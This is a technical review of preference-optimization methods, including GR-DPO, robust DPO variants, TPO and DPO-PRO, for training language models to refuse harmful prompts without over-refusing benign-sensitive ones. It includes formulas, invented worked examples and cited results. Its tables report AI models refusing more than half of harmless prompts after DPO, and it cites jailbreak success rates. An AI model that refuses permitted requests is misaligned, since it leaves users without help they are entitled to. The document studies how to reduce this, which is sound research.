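The simplest case is a linear model trained with a squared loss, with more parameters than training examples. Each gradient step changes the parameters by a weighted sum of the training inputs, so the total change is also a weighted sum of them. If no input is a weighted sum of the others, exactly one such change fits every example, so any weighting that brings the training loss to zero ends at the same parameters. The researchers checked this on six images of handwritten digits, five zeros and a one, and found that average training,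 fixed weights and group DRO all converged to the same parameters.

With a logistic loss, such as DPO's, the parameters grow without limit, but their direction settles. If the training loss goes to zero and no example's weight shrinks to zero, a linear model approaches the direction that maximizes the smallest margin on any example. This direction doesn't depend on the example weights. *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) derives the same maximum-margin direction for DPO, assuming that the margin h is approximately linear in the parameters and that the model can satisfy every pair.

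In the GR-IPO regression formula, the group weights W cancel out when the model has exactly as many parameters as pairs and the matrix S is invertible, because (SᵀWS)⁻¹SᵀW then equals S⁻¹. In the synthetic tests by Ramesh and colleagues, four parameters had to fit 300 pairs, so the weights had a lot of influence. For their survey experiment, they fine-tuned Gemma-2B on about 2,000 pairs. A model with billions of parameters can probably fit that many pairs exactly, so the gain there may have depended on the schedule, which cut the learning rate whenever the validation loss stopped improving.

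Weak regularization doesn't restore the group weights' influence. Zhai and colleagues prove that if a regularized model's training loss falls below ε, its outputs differ from those of ordinary training by an amount roughly proportional to √ε. In the digit experiment, all three methods still reached the same solution with a penalty of 0.1. A penalty of 10 led them to different solutions but also kept the training loss above zero.

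These theorems apply to linear models and extremely wide networks trained with plain gradient descent, mostly for unlimited time. *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (2017) notes that optimizers such as Adam don't share gradient descent's tendency toward the maximum-margin solution. Ramesh and colleagues used a relative of Adam in the survey experiment. The theorems are therefore a reason for caution about long training runs, but they don't predict how any particular language model will behave.

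### Results on language models

No published study appears to test GR-DPO on refusals at different training lengths. The closest recent results come from other kinds of fine-tuning.

*Filter-then-Weight* (2026) reports that reweighting individual examples can improve language model fine-tuning, but only if the method accounts for how the optimizer rescales gradients. With raw gradients, the weights were counterproductive. This is evidence that weights can matter in large models, though the method weights individual examples, not groups. *STaR-DRO* (2026) applies group-robust weights to supervised fine-tuning and mentions preference optimization only as a possible extension.

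The make-up of the preference data does affect DPO. *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (2025) compared training sets in which 10 or 90 percent of the examples carried a misleading pattern. On one instruction-following task, the accuracy of the DPO models was 40.1 percent with the 10 percent set and 37.1 percent with the 90 percent set. Accuracy fell for all three sizes of Llama model tested. The experiment changed the data, not the group weights, so it is closer to adding benign-sensitive prompts than to GR-DPO.

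Overfitting can also severely reduce performance on one group while the others still do well. *Self-Evolution for Multi-Turn Tool-Calling Agents via Divergence-Point Preference Learning* (2026) tested 16 combinations of β, learning rate and number of steps on customer-service tasks. One combination improved the airline, retail and banking scores, but another led to overfitting, and the banking score fell to 0.01.

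### Choosing β and the number of epochs

In DPO, β affects how soon a pair stops influencing training. At a margin h of 20, the factor σ(−βh) that scales each update is 0.12 with β = 0.1 but only about 0.00005 with β = 0.5. A larger β therefore tends to keep margins smaller over the same number of epochs. *Structured Style-Rewrite with Chain-of-Thought Planning for Low-Resource Character Dialogue* (2026) uses β = 0.1, which it calls the standard default, because it expects a larger value to constrain the model too much and a smaller one to risk over-optimization.

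In the harmful and benign-sensitive groups, where the labels are nearly unanimous, a larger β only slows the growth of the margin, and the number of epochs sets the limit. Neither IPO nor the robust loss of Jian and Yang pushes the margin to grow without bound. But the group weights can still have no effect. If a model reaches the IPO target on every pair, for example, all the group losses are zero.

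A developer should therefore try a few values of β and save checkpoints often, perhaps several per epoch, because the useful part of training may be short. In Idrissi and colleagues' experiments on MultiNLI, equal sampling worked best after two epochs and group DRO after about five.

Another approach is to reduce the damage from over-optimization. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) divides the preference pairs into subsets, trains a small LoRA model on each and favours responses that are likely under all of these models. It reports consistent gains over DPO on models of 7 to 34 billion parameters. But if 200 benign-sensitive pairs were split across four subsets, each LoRA model would train on only 50 of them.

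### Held-out losses and signs of memorization

Group losses on training pairs stop being informative once the model has memorized those pairs. The following figures are invented.

| Group | Training loss, epoch 1 | Held-out loss, epoch 1 | Training loss, epoch 6 | Held-out loss, epoch 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.02 | 0.30 |
| Benign-sensitive | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.01 | 0.95 |
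| Ordinary | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.03 | 0.70 |

After six epochs, the benign-sensitive group has the lowest training loss but by far the highest held-out loss, above its starting value of 0.69. The training losses differ by at most 0.02, so with a step size of 0.5 each update changes the ratio between two weights by no more than 1 percent. These small changes shift weight toward the ordinary group. The signs of this kind of overfitting are training losses near zero in every group, held-out losses that are far apart, and group weights that have almost stopped changing.

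The held-out pairs need group labels. When Idrissi and colleagues chose settings and stopping points by average accuracy instead of worst-group accuracy, group DRO lost 14.9 points of worst-group accuracy and equal sampling lost 17.2. They conclude that group labels matter more for choosing a model than for training it. All rewordings of one request should go on the same side of the split, because otherwise a model that has memorized the request will appear to generalize.

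A developer could also calculate the group weights from held-out losses, which would still differ between groups after the training losses had fallen to near zero. The pairs used to set the weights couldn't then also serve as an independent check on when to stop training, so the developer would need a third set of pairs. A group of 200 pairs is small to split three ways.

Rising held-out loss can warn of overfitting, but it doesn't directly measure a model's behaviour. Barla and colleagues call held-out loss a loose proxy for response quality and consider it unreliable for early stopping in DPO. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that a 7-billion-parameter model trained on worked reasoning kept improving on separate tests with more epochs, even as its validation loss rose. That model was trained by imitation on reasoning tasks, so the result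 may not apply to preference training on refusals.

Stopping at the lowest validation loss does not rule out memorization either. *Early Detection and Reduction of Memorisation for Domain Adaptation and Instruction Tuning* (2025) found that models memorized text at a high rate in the early epochs, before validation perplexity or task performance reached its best value. A smaller learning rate may only delay the problem. In *Unveiling Over-Memorization in Finetuning LLMs for Reasoning Tasks* (2025), test perplexity at a learning rate of 0.00002 was fairly low after 10 epochs but rose to 16 after 20, about as high as with a rate ten times larger.

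The safest procedure is to use the loss gap as an early warning and choose the checkpoint by how often it refuses held-out benign-sensitive prompts and how often it complies with held-out harmful ones. Across the 16 customer-service runs, *Self-Evolution for Multi-Turn Tool-Calling Agents via Divergence-Point Preference Learning* found that an increase in the likelihood of the preferred responses was a better guide to choosing checkpoints than the margin or preference accuracy.

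### Balanced sampling as the first baseline

The first run to compare with GR-DPO is ordinary DPO that samples each group equally often. It needs no step size for the weights, and one noisy loss can't shift the balance between groups. If GR-DPO beats size-proportional DPO but not this run, the gain came from giving the small group more training, not from adjusting the weights during training.

Equal sampling also acts partly like discarding data. In the hypothetical training set, 3,000 steps with one pair each would include about 1,000 draws from each group. The model would see each benign-sensitive pair five times on average, but would see only about 940 of the 8,000 ordinary pairs at all. Actually discarding pairs until the groups were equal would leave 600 of the 10,000. Discarding was about seven times faster than group DRO in Idrissi and colleagues' tests, so it is a quick second baseline.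 However, losing 97.5 percent of the ordinary pairs could reduce general helpfulness.

Both baselines should get the same number of trial settings as GR-DPO and the same rule for choosing a checkpoint. Otherwise, the comparison may only measure which method got more tuning. Tuned fixed weights are an even stronger baseline, but they need more runs.

Balanced training can also serve as the first stage of a worst-group run. *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) trains an image classifier with equal group weights for the first few epochs and then lets group DRO change them, because group DRO is sensitive to random starting values and noisy minority examples early in training. In GR-DPO, this would keep a few unusual benign-sensitive pairs from determining the early weights. The equal-weight stage has to be short, because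 changing the weights will have little effect once the training losses are close to zero.

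## Protecting against new prompts and unreliable labels

Group weights, however a developer sets them, protect only against changes in the mix of known groups. Jian and Yang point out that worst-group training treats the contents of each group as fixed. In practice, users phrase prompts in ways that the training set doesn't cover, and some preference labels are wrong.

Suppose 180 of the 200 benign-sensitive pairs in the hypothetical training set contain violent words and have an average loss of 0.3, while the other 20 are about medication and have an average loss of 1.3. The group's average loss is 0.4. If another group's loss is higher, GR-DPO might give this group little weight, yet a pharmacy chatbot that received only the medication questions would have an expected loss of 1.3. New slang that appears in no training pair is even harder to deal with, because it adds nothing to any group's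 loss and no choice of group weights will help.

Several other versions of DPO instead guard against every distribution within a certain distance of the training data, usually by minimizing the worst-case loss over those distributions. This distance is called the radius. A radius of zero gives ordinary DPO, while a larger radius protects against bigger changes but makes training more cautious.

### Total variation

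The total variation distance between two distributions is the share of probability that has to move to turn one into the other. If ordinary prompts make up 80 percent of prompts in training and 60 percent in deployment, and the rest are benign-sensitive in both cases, the distance is 0.2.

Mandal, Sasnauskas and Radanović (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, use this distance to protect DPO against changes in the prompts. Each training step takes a batch of n pairs, which start with equal weights of 1/n, and finds the weights w that make the batch loss as high as possible:

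max_w Σ_i w_i ℓ_i, where no weight is negative, the weights sum to one and ½ Σ_i |w_i − 1/n| ≤ ρ

Here ℓ_i = −log σ(βh) is the DPO loss on pair i, and ρ is the radius. A gradient step on the reweighted loss then updates the model.

In a batch of five pairs with invented losses and ρ = 0.2, an imaginary adversary trying to raise the loss moves 20 percent of the batch's total weight from the easiest pair to the hardest.

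| Prompt | Loss | Weight in DPO | Weight at ρ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "How do I blow up a house?" | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0 |
| "How do I boil an egg?" | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| "What is 180 degrees Celsius in Fahrenheit?" | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| "How do I blow up a balloon?" | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| "How do I kill the weeds in my patio?" | 1.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

The batch loss rises from 0.60 to 0.86. With ρ = 0.4, the egg question would lose its weight too, and the loss would be 1.08. At ρ = 0.8, the weed question would have all the weight, so a larger radius would change nothing.

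The weed question gets extra training even though nobody labelled it benign-sensitive. But the only harmful pair in the batch no longer affects this step. And because the rule uses only the loss, a harmful request mislabelled as harmless would have its weight doubled in the same way.

A single pair matters even more in a larger batch. With 64 pairs and ρ = 0.2, the hardest pair has a weight of 0.216, about 14 times its usual 1/64, and the easiest 12 have zero weight.

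Mandal and colleagues prove that the method converges for models that are log-linear in their parameters, provided the batches are large enough. The required batch size depends on J, the largest gap between the log-probabilities the reference policy gives to the two responses in any pair, and grows with roughly the square of J when J is large. This gap can be wide in refusal data, and was 28 in the balloon example.

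In their main experiments, they trained Gemma-2B on 400,000 pairs from Unified-Feedback, a general preference dataset, and compared the method with ordinary DPO but not GR-DPO. They tested on held-out data from the same collection and on two other datasets. Of those two, HHH-Alignment, which covers helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, is closer to safety. Scores are in percent.

| Method | Unified-Feedback | HHH-Alignment | MT-Bench |
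|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 60.9 | 69.2 | 61.1 |
| ρ = 0.2 | 61.7 | 69.0 | 62.5 |
| ρ = 0.4 | 62.2 | 68.5 | 64.4 |
| ρ = 0.8 | 64.4 | 70.6 | 63.5 |
| ρ = 1.0 | 64.5 | 64.5 | 62.5 |

The robust version did better on MT-Bench at every radius. On HHH-Alignment, it was slightly worse than DPO up to a radius of 0.4, 1.4 points better at 0.8 and 4.7 points worse at 1.0. A developer would therefore have to tune the radius on data that resemble the new prompts.

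Mandal and colleagues also applied the idea to reward models and reinforcement learning, and scored both on the safety section of the RewardBench benchmark. The reward model's safety score was 81.0 without robust training, 80.9 at ρ = 0.2 and 71.2 at ρ = 0.4. These scores measure whether a model ranks the better of two given responses higher, not how often it refuses.

### KL divergence and Wasserstein distance

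KL divergence measures the average log-ratio between the probabilities in a new distribution and those in the training data. It is infinite if the new distribution contains anything that the training data lack, so a KL set can only change how much the existing pairs count. Xu and colleagues show that the worst case in such a set gives pair i a weight of

w_i ∝ e^(ℓ_i/τ)

KLDPO minimizes Σ_i w_i ℓ_i with these weights. A lower temperature τ corresponds to a larger radius and puts more weight on the pairs with the highest loss. GR-DPO applies the same kind of exponential to each group's accumulated loss, while KLDPO applies it to the current loss on each pair.

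Xu and colleagues used very low temperatures, from 0.1 down to 0.005. If two pairs' losses differ by 0.05, the formula gives the harder pair 1.6 times the other's weight at τ = 0.1 and about 22,000 times at τ = 0.005. The weights may be fairly even early in DPO, when every loss is close to 0.69, but later one unusual pair could have nearly all of the weight.

Wasserstein distance takes into account how far probability moves as well as how much. Changing a prompt into a similar one costs little, and changing it into something unrelated costs a lot. A Wasserstein set can therefore include prompts that are missing from the training data, as long as they resemble some that are there. Finding the exact worst case is impractical for a language model, so the second method, WDPO, uses an approximation that holds for small radii and large datasets:

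loss = average of ℓ_i + ρ √(average of ‖∇_z ℓ_i‖²)

Here ∇_z ℓ_i is the gradient of the loss with respect to the data point z instead of the model's parameters. The added term is large when a small change to the input would change the loss sharply, as it might for a model that refuses because of a single word. A larger ρ penalizes this sensitivity more.

Both methods need more data than ordinary DPO for an equally tight error guarantee. Xu and colleagues prove, again for log-linear models, that the error in the learned parameters shrinks at least as fast as n^(−1/4) for n pairs, compared with n^(−1/2) for DPO. Halving the bound therefore takes 16 times as many pairs, compared with four times as many for DPO. It is not known whether a better analysis could close this gap.

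In one experiment, they trained GPT-2 on preferences that mostly rewarded fearful text, then tested it with preferences that increasingly rewarded anger. DPO got much worse as the preferences shifted, while both robust methods stayed stable. In another, they trained Llama-3.2-1B on pairs of goals such as truthfulness and complexity. Both robust methods did better than DPO on all five test goals, three of which were not in training.

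Xu and colleagues also tested larger models on general benchmarks. On the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, KLDPO at τ = 0.01 scored higher than DPO on IFEval, a test of following instructions (75 percent against 62), and on mathematics (22 percent against 3), but lower on multistep reasoning (36 percent against 44). The DPO baseline may have been unusually weak, since Jian and Yang trained the same model with ordinary DPO on other data and scored 75.4 percent on IFEval and 19.5 percent on mathematics, about the same as KLDPO. KLDPO was the only one of their own methods that Xu and colleagues ran on the 8-billion model, because the others needed too much computation.

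None of these main experiments measured refusals, and DPO was the only baseline. Xu and colleagues mention GRPO as related work that, unlike their method, requires the developer to know the groups.

### Unreliable preferences

Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models*, distinguish two kinds of noise, low-quality text and pairs with reversed preferences. When they trained GPT-2-large to write positive movie reviews, swapping the responses in 40 percent of pairs made DPO perform much worse. Lowering β did not restore its performance.

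A lower β did help when the reference policy was trained entirely on low-quality text; β = 0.01 then beat β = 0.1. On HH, a dialogue dataset, the best β also fell as the reference policy's training data included more rejected responses.

Their method for swapped preferences, Dr. DPO, replaces the average loss with

loss = −β′ log(average of e^(−ℓ_i/β′))

where β′ is a second positive setting. Each pair then influences training in proportion to e^(−ℓ_i/β′), so pairs with a high loss count for less. At β′ = 1, this factor is σ(βh), the probability that the model itself gives to the recorded preference. A larger β′ brings the method closer to ordinary DPO. Wu, Xie and colleagues describe Dr. DPO as optimizing against the worst case, but the formula favours the distribution on which the model already does best.

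The table gives the weights of the same five pairs under each method.

| Loss | DPO | Total variation, ρ = 0.2 | KLDPO, τ = 1 | Dr. DPO, β′ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.11 | 0.30 |
| 0.3 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.13 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| 1.4 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.08 |

Dr. DPO is the right choice if the hardest pair is a harmful request with a compliant preferred response, but it makes the problem worse if the hardest pair is the weed question, because it gives almost no weight to the prompt that the model most needs to learn. The loss is the same in both cases, so no rule based only on the loss can distinguish them.

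Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, leave the prompts alone. They argue that sets covering all of the data give weight to very unlikely prompts and responses, which makes training too cautious. Their method, DPO-PRO, starts from the probability q that people prefer the first response to the second, and considers every probability p that satisfies

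(p − q)² / (q(1 − q)) ≤ ρ

This is a chi-squared distance, which measures the squared change in a probability relative to how uncertain it was. If the model currently leans toward the first response, the worst case is p̂ = q − √(ρq(1 − q)), or zero if that is negative. If it leans the other way, the minus becomes a plus, with an upper limit of one. The loss on the pair is then

p̂ × (loss if the first response wins) + (1 − p̂) × (loss if the second wins)

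In effect, the model learns a weaker preference than the labellers expressed. For β = 0.1 and ρ = 0.1, the margins that minimize the loss are:

| Labellers who prefer the first response | Worst-case probability | Best margin in DPO | Best margin in DPO-PRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 95.9% | 46 | 31 |
| 90% | 80.5% | 22 | 14 |
| 70% | 55.5% | 8.5 | 2.2 |

The method needs a probability q for each pair, which a developer can get from several labellers, repeated queries to a model or the scores of a reward model. With a single yes-or-no label, as is usual in the harmful and benign-sensitive groups, q is 0 or 1, the worst case equals q, and DPO-PRO reduces to ordinary DPO. Kim and colleagues suggest changing the label from 1 to slightly less than 1 in such cases. Repeated queries wouldn't help if the judge consistently passes harmful prompts, because q would stay near 1.

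They trained Microsoft's small Phi-3-mini model on UltraFeedback, a general dataset of 60,000 pairs, after flipping some of the preferences. The table shows how often, in percent, a reward model scored the trained model's response above the dataset's preferred response.

| Method | No flips | 30% flipped | 60% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 29.8 | 28.2 | 21.8 |
| Dr. DPO | 29.4 | 29.1 | 21.4 |
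| DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.008 | 32.6 | 27.8 | 22.0 |
| DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.1 | 27.2 | 27.0 | 24.1 |

Kim and colleagues write that DPO-PRO beat the baselines at every noise level on this measure, but both baselines beat it at 30 percent noise. At 60 percent, most training preferences are wrong, so a method that learns less from its labels has an advantage.

In a second test, Llama 3 8B wrote scoring rules for a maternal health programme that decides whom to call. With clean labels, DPO won 55 percent of comparisons and DPO-PRO won 35 percent. With 30 percent of the labels flipped, DPO fell to 45 percent and DPO-PRO rose to 64 percent. A method would not normally improve that much when its labels get worse, so the measure may be noisy. Neither test involved refusals or GR-DPO.

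### Three kinds of change at once

TPO, the method Jian and Yang propose, combines protection against changes in the groups, the prompts and the preferences, with a separate radius for each.

For preferences, the method assumes that up to a share ρ_label of the labels might be wrong. The worst case adds a penalty to the ordinary loss on each pair:

pair loss = −log σ(βh) + ρ_label × max(βh, 0)

When ρ_label is between 0 and ½, the loss is lowest at βh = log((1 − ρ_label)/ρ_label). With β = 0.1, this gives a target margin of 46 if ρ_label = 0.01 and 29 if it is 0.05. Unlike DPO-PRO, the penalty works with yes-or-no labels. The radius can also differ between groups, so a developer could use 0.01 for harmful prompts that people have checked and 0.05 for benign-sensitive prompts that a lenient model labelled.

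For prompts, TPO uses a Wasserstein set. Before each update, it searches for the small change δ to the prompt's embedding, its representation as a list of numbers, that does the most damage:

max_δ [pair loss with the prompt shifted by δ − (γ/2) ‖δ‖²], where ‖δ‖² ≤ 2ρ_prompt

The model then trains on the shifted prompt. The constant γ sets the penalty for large shifts. The group weights follow the same exponential update as in GR-DPO but must stay within ρ_group of the groups' shares of the data.

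Keeping the same two responses when the prompt shifts could be a problem for refusals. "How do I blow up a balloon?" and "How do I blow up a house?" have nearly the same wording but need opposite responses. If the shift moves the balloon question toward the house question, training rewards giving instructions in reply to a more harmful question. The model may learn to ignore slang and synonyms if the radius is small, but it may lose the distinction that refusal training is supposed to teach if the radius is large. This is an inference, because Jian and Yang did not test refusals.

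The experiments used preferences about emotional text, with the pairs sorted into six groups by clustering their embeddings, and changed the test conditions in three ways. The group test changed the groups' shares from between 3 and 40 percent each to equal shares. The prompt test replaced at most one word with a synonym, and the preference test shifted the target emotion from fear toward anger. The table shows worst-group accuracy in percent for Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model.

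| Method | Groups change | Prompts change | Preferences change | All three change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 76.2 | 77.0 | 78.2 | 76.4 |
| Dr. DPO | 77.1 | 76.8 | 75.9 | 75.2 |
| WDPO | 78.9 | 82.2 | 81.5 | 78.8 |
| TPO, groups only | 76.8 | 78.3 | 79.2 | 76.1 |
| TPO, prompts only | 80.4 | 81.1 | 83.0 | 79.7 |
| TPO, preferences only | 78.0 | 79.8 | 80.0 | 76.1 |
| TPO, all three | 81.7 | 82.6 | 82.3 | 79.9 |

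Even when only the group proportions changed, group weighting alone gained just 0.6 points over DPO here and nothing on Llama-3.2-1B, where both scored 83.4 percent. Across three runs, the standard deviations for these scores were between about 1 and 2 points. Prompt shifting gained 4 points on the same test without changing the group weights, and WDPO, which doesn't use group labels, gained almost 3.

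Jian and Yang list GRPO among their baselines, but their results table contains only the groups-only version of TPO, which they describe as equivalent. The two methods aren't quite the same, because the largest ρ_group they tried was 0.2, which let at most 20 percentage points of weight move between groups, whereas GR-DPO has no such limit. They also chose settings by average accuracy, which Idrissi and colleagues found works poorly for choosing group-robust models. The experiment is therefore weak evidence against GR-DPO, though it suggests that changes inside the groups can matter as much as changes in their proportions.

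A separate test flipped between 10 and 40 percent of the training preferences, with TPO using only its preference penalty. When the flips were random, rDPO did best, which Chowdhury and colleagues designed for a known rate of random flips. When the flips targeted the most clear-cut pairs, Dr. DPO did well at low rates and TPO did best at high ones. TPO scored about the same as DPO on general benchmarks, apart from gains of up to 4 points on IFEval for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1.

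TPO is also the hardest of these methods to tune. Its three radii, γ, and the step size for the group weights can be combined in 640 ways within the ranges that Jian and Yang searched.

### Doing without group labels

The methods differ in what they need from the developer and in which pairs they emphasize.

| Method | Extra labels needed | Effect on training | Can cover wording missing from the data |
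|---|---|---|---|
| GR-DPO | A group for each pair | More weight on high-loss groups | No |
| Total variation DPO | None | More weight on the hardest pair in a batch | No |
| KLDPO | None | More weight on hard pairs | No |
| WDPO | None | Penalizes sensitivity to small changes | Only similar wording |
| Dr. DPO | None | Less weight on hard pairs | No |
| DPO-PRO | A preference probability for each pair | Weakens uncertain preferences | No |
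| TPO | A group for each pair | Limited group weighting, shifted prompts, smaller margins | Only similar wording |

Reweighting individual pairs can reveal problems that the group labels hide. In the example at the start of this section, total variation DPO and KLDPO would give more weight to the 20 medication pairs with a loss of 1.3, even though the benign-sensitive group as a whole looked fine.

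The drawback is that they also emphasize every other kind of hard pair. If 5 percent of the 8,000 ordinary pairs have strange prompts or disputed labels, those 400 pairs are twice as many as the entire benign-sensitive group. Most of the extra weight could go to them and have no effect on refusals. GR-DPO is less vulnerable because it averages those 400 losses with 7,600 others before it updates the weights.

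One compromise is to keep the three groups and reweight pairs only within the benign-sensitive group. An odd ordinary prompt then can't take weight from an over-refused question, though a harmful request mislabeled as benign-sensitive still could. A developer can reduce that risk by having people read the benign-sensitive pairs with the highest losses before any reweighting. With only 200 pairs, they could read them all. None of the experiments described here tried this combination.

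Reweighting the training data and slightly shifting embeddings can't cover prompts whose wording is unlike anything in that data. The developer has to collect such prompts and add them.

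## Fixed weights and data proportions as the alternative

A developer who collects new benign-sensitive prompts has to decide how many to add and how much weight to give each. GR-DPO sets the weights during training. The simpler approach is to choose both the number and the weights by hand, train the model, measure its refusals and harmful compliance, and adjust.

### Choosing the weights by hand

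The objective is a weighted sum of the group losses:

loss = w_harmful L_harmful + w_sensitive L_sensitive + w_ordinary L_ordinary

The group weights stay the same throughout training. Ordinary DPO weights each group by its share of the pairs, so a developer can change the balance by adjusting either the weights or the data. In the hypothetical training set, raising the benign-sensitive group from 2 to 20 percent of the objective means either counting each of its 200 pairs ten times as heavily as in ordinary DPO or adding 2,250 new pairs. New pairs cost more than reweighting but add new wording.

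Tuning the weights takes many runs, but it lets the developer put more weight on the group whose failures matter most. For three groups whose weights sum to 1, there are 36 combinations in steps of 0.1 with no weight below 0.1. Equal weights are a sensible place to start because balanced sampling worked well with classifiers.

### Mixing helpfulness and harmlessness data

Developers were balancing these goals before DPO existed. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) collected two datasets at Anthropic for *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Crowdworkers who asked a model for ordinary help chose the more helpful of two responses, while those who tried to provoke bad behaviour chose the more harmful one. Reward models trained mainly on one dataset did much worse than chance on the other. For example, a reward model trained only to favour useful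 answers will tend to score a response higher if it helps plan a bank robbery.

Reward models trained on a mixture of the two datasets learned the preferences in both, and larger models were much less sensitive to the proportions. Hand-tuned proportions may therefore matter most for small models. The largest reward model had 52 billion parameters, far more than the models in the GR-DPO experiments. However, this result is about how well reward models rank responses, not how often a chatbot refuses.

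Later in 2022, Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* started from a model trained only on human feedback about helpfulness and used AI feedback to make it harmless. DPO then removed the separate reward model, so the data proportions now affect the language model directly. Developers also now treat harmless prompts that sound dangerous as a separate group. Neither of the instructions Bai and colleagues gave their crowdworkers would have produced many of these prompts.

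### How much safety data to add

Tan, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Equilibrate RLHF*, tested the proportions with DPO at Alibaba. They divide safety data into three kinds:

- **Explicit harmful data (EHD)** contains harmful content without malicious intent, such as a slur or a banned term.
- **Implicit harmful data (IHD)** has malicious intent but no explicit harmful content, as in sarcasm, insults or attempts to lure the model into something bad.
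- **Mixed risk data (MHD)** has both.

These kinds do not correspond one-to-one with the three groups of prompts. A question that mentions a dangerous drug for an innocent reason would count as EHD, but it is benign-sensitive under the definitions used here. IHD is similar to blandly worded harmful requests, which could form a fourth group.

Tan and colleagues trained Alibaba's Qwen2-7B on about 260,000 general examples mixed with increasing amounts of safety data. The model's safety score, the share of responses that GPT-4 judged harmless, rose quickly on IHD and then levelled off. On EHD it kept rising slowly, while general ability declined. They attribute the difference to knowledge, since a model that doesn't know that acetaminophen is a common painkiller and acetomorphine is heroin can't learn the right response from more examples of refusing.

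The table compares ordinary DPO with the paper's method. BeaverTails is a public safety dataset, and Bal-Safe is a set of 10,000 hard prompts from the company's search app. General ability is the average score on a dozen tests of knowledge, reasoning and coding. All scores are percentages.

| Model | Training | Safety examples | BeaverTails | Bal-Safe | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
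| Llama 3 8B | None | 0 | 95.4 | 53.8 | 67.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | DPO | 20,000 | 97.2 | 70.9 | 67.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | DPO | 60,000 | 99.3 | 77.6 | 59.8 |
| Llama 3 8B | Their method | 14,000 | 98.2 | 90.2 | 67.9 |
| Qwen2 7B | None | 0 | 93.0 | 54.5 | 79.5 |
| Qwen2 7B | DPO | 20,000 | 95.3 | 69.9 | 79.3 |
| Qwen2 7B | DPO | 60,000 | 98.2 | 76.6 | 71.0 |
| Qwen2 7B | Their method | 14,000 | 97.1 | 90.8 | 80.4 |

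DPO with 20,000 safety examples, about 7 percent of the data, reduced general ability almost not at all, but with 60,000, about 19 percent, it reduced it by 7 to 9 points. The harmful group makes up 18 percent of the hypothetical training set, which may already be too high, although the two datasets are very different.

Their own method used 10,000 EHD, 3,000 IHD and 1,000 MHD examples, 14,000 in total. For every 100 general examples, they recommend roughly 3 to 5 EHD, 1 to 2 IHD and 0.5 to 1 MHD. For 8,000 ordinary pairs, that is about 390 to 640 safety pairs, compared with 1,800 harmful pairs in the hypothetical set.

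The weighting scheme applies to parts of responses rather than to groups. It keeps the parts of a preferred response that score above the average reward and the parts of a rejected response that score at or below it, and masks out the rest, so training concentrates on the words that make a response safe or unsafe. The data mix and the mask change together in the table, but in a separate comparison at 14,000 safety examples, the mask accounted for part of the gain.

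None of these tests measures over-refusal. A refusal counts as a harmless response, so a model could decline to explain how to kill weeds without losing a point on the general tests. The EHD result is still a useful warning for worst-group training, because it suggests that extra weight on such a group may not fix the problem. No training method that Tan and colleagues tried brought the EHD score above 90 percent, but letting the model look up information and check its own answer raised it from 72.9 to 90.1 percent.

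### Giving some harmful examples less weight

A developer can also vary the weights within the harmful group. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) observe in *Understanding and Mitigating Over-refusal for Large Language Models via Representation Intervention* that some harmful prompts are much more similar to over-refused ones, to the model, than others are. They suspect that over-refusal comes from training equally hard on all harmful prompts.

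Their method doesn't use preference pairs. It changes the model's internal representation of harmful exchanges until it no longer resembles the original one, and it weights the harmful examples in each batch by

w_i = e^(−s_i/T) / Σ_j e^(−s_j/T)

Here s_i is the cosine similarity between example i and the average representation of 1,000 over-refused prompts, and T controls how even the weights are. Suppose four harmful examples have similarities of 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3. With T = 0.5, their weights are 0.12, 0.19, 0.28 and 0.41, so the example most similar to the over-refused average gets the least weight.

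The method also puts the beginning of a harmful answer before each refusal in the training data, so the model learns to refuse after seeing more context. The table shows, in percent, the average success rate of jailbreak attacks and the average refusal rate on three sets of harmless prompts. CB is an earlier method that also works on representations.

| Method | Llama 3 8B, attacks | Llama 3 8B, refusals | Mistral 7B, attacks | Mistral 7B, refusals | Qwen2.5 7B, attacks | Qwen2.5 7B, refusals |
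|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 13.7 | 40.3 | 46.1 | 13.5 | 18.1 | 15.1 |
| DPO | 5.2 | 55.9 | 16.9 | 59.7 | 6.3 | 56.8 |
| CB | 7.5 | 45.2 | 9.3 | 37.5 | 16.9 | 15.6 |
| Zhang, Chen and colleagues | 8.6 | 25.4 | 12.2 | 21.0 | 17.1 | 14.8 |

DPO made all three models much safer but left them refusing more than half of the harmless prompts. The weighted method's effect varied by model. It worked well on Llama, caused some extra refusals in Mistral and barely changed Qwen.

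These results don't isolate the effect of the weights, because the method changed the training data too. The printed formula also averages over the batch after scaling the weights to sum to one. With four examples, this makes the term a quarter of its unweighted size. If the code does the same, some of the drop in refusals may come from less safety training.

The ranking of the methods depends on how much weight the developer gives to safety. When Zhang, Chen and colleagues average the two rates, their method ranks first on all three models. For high-risk uses such as healthcare, they recommend giving safety a weight of 0.7 to 0.9. At 0.9, based on their figures, DPO ties their method on Llama and does much better on Qwen, while four other methods do better than theirs on Mistral.

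POROver, cited in *Mitigating LLM Over-Refusal via Dynamic Semantic Routing Calibration* (2026), is closer to GR-DPO because it uses preference pairs. It combines overgeneration (producing more candidate responses than needed) with preference optimization to improve safety and reduce over-refusal. Like the EVOREFUSE experiment, it does not use worst-group weights.

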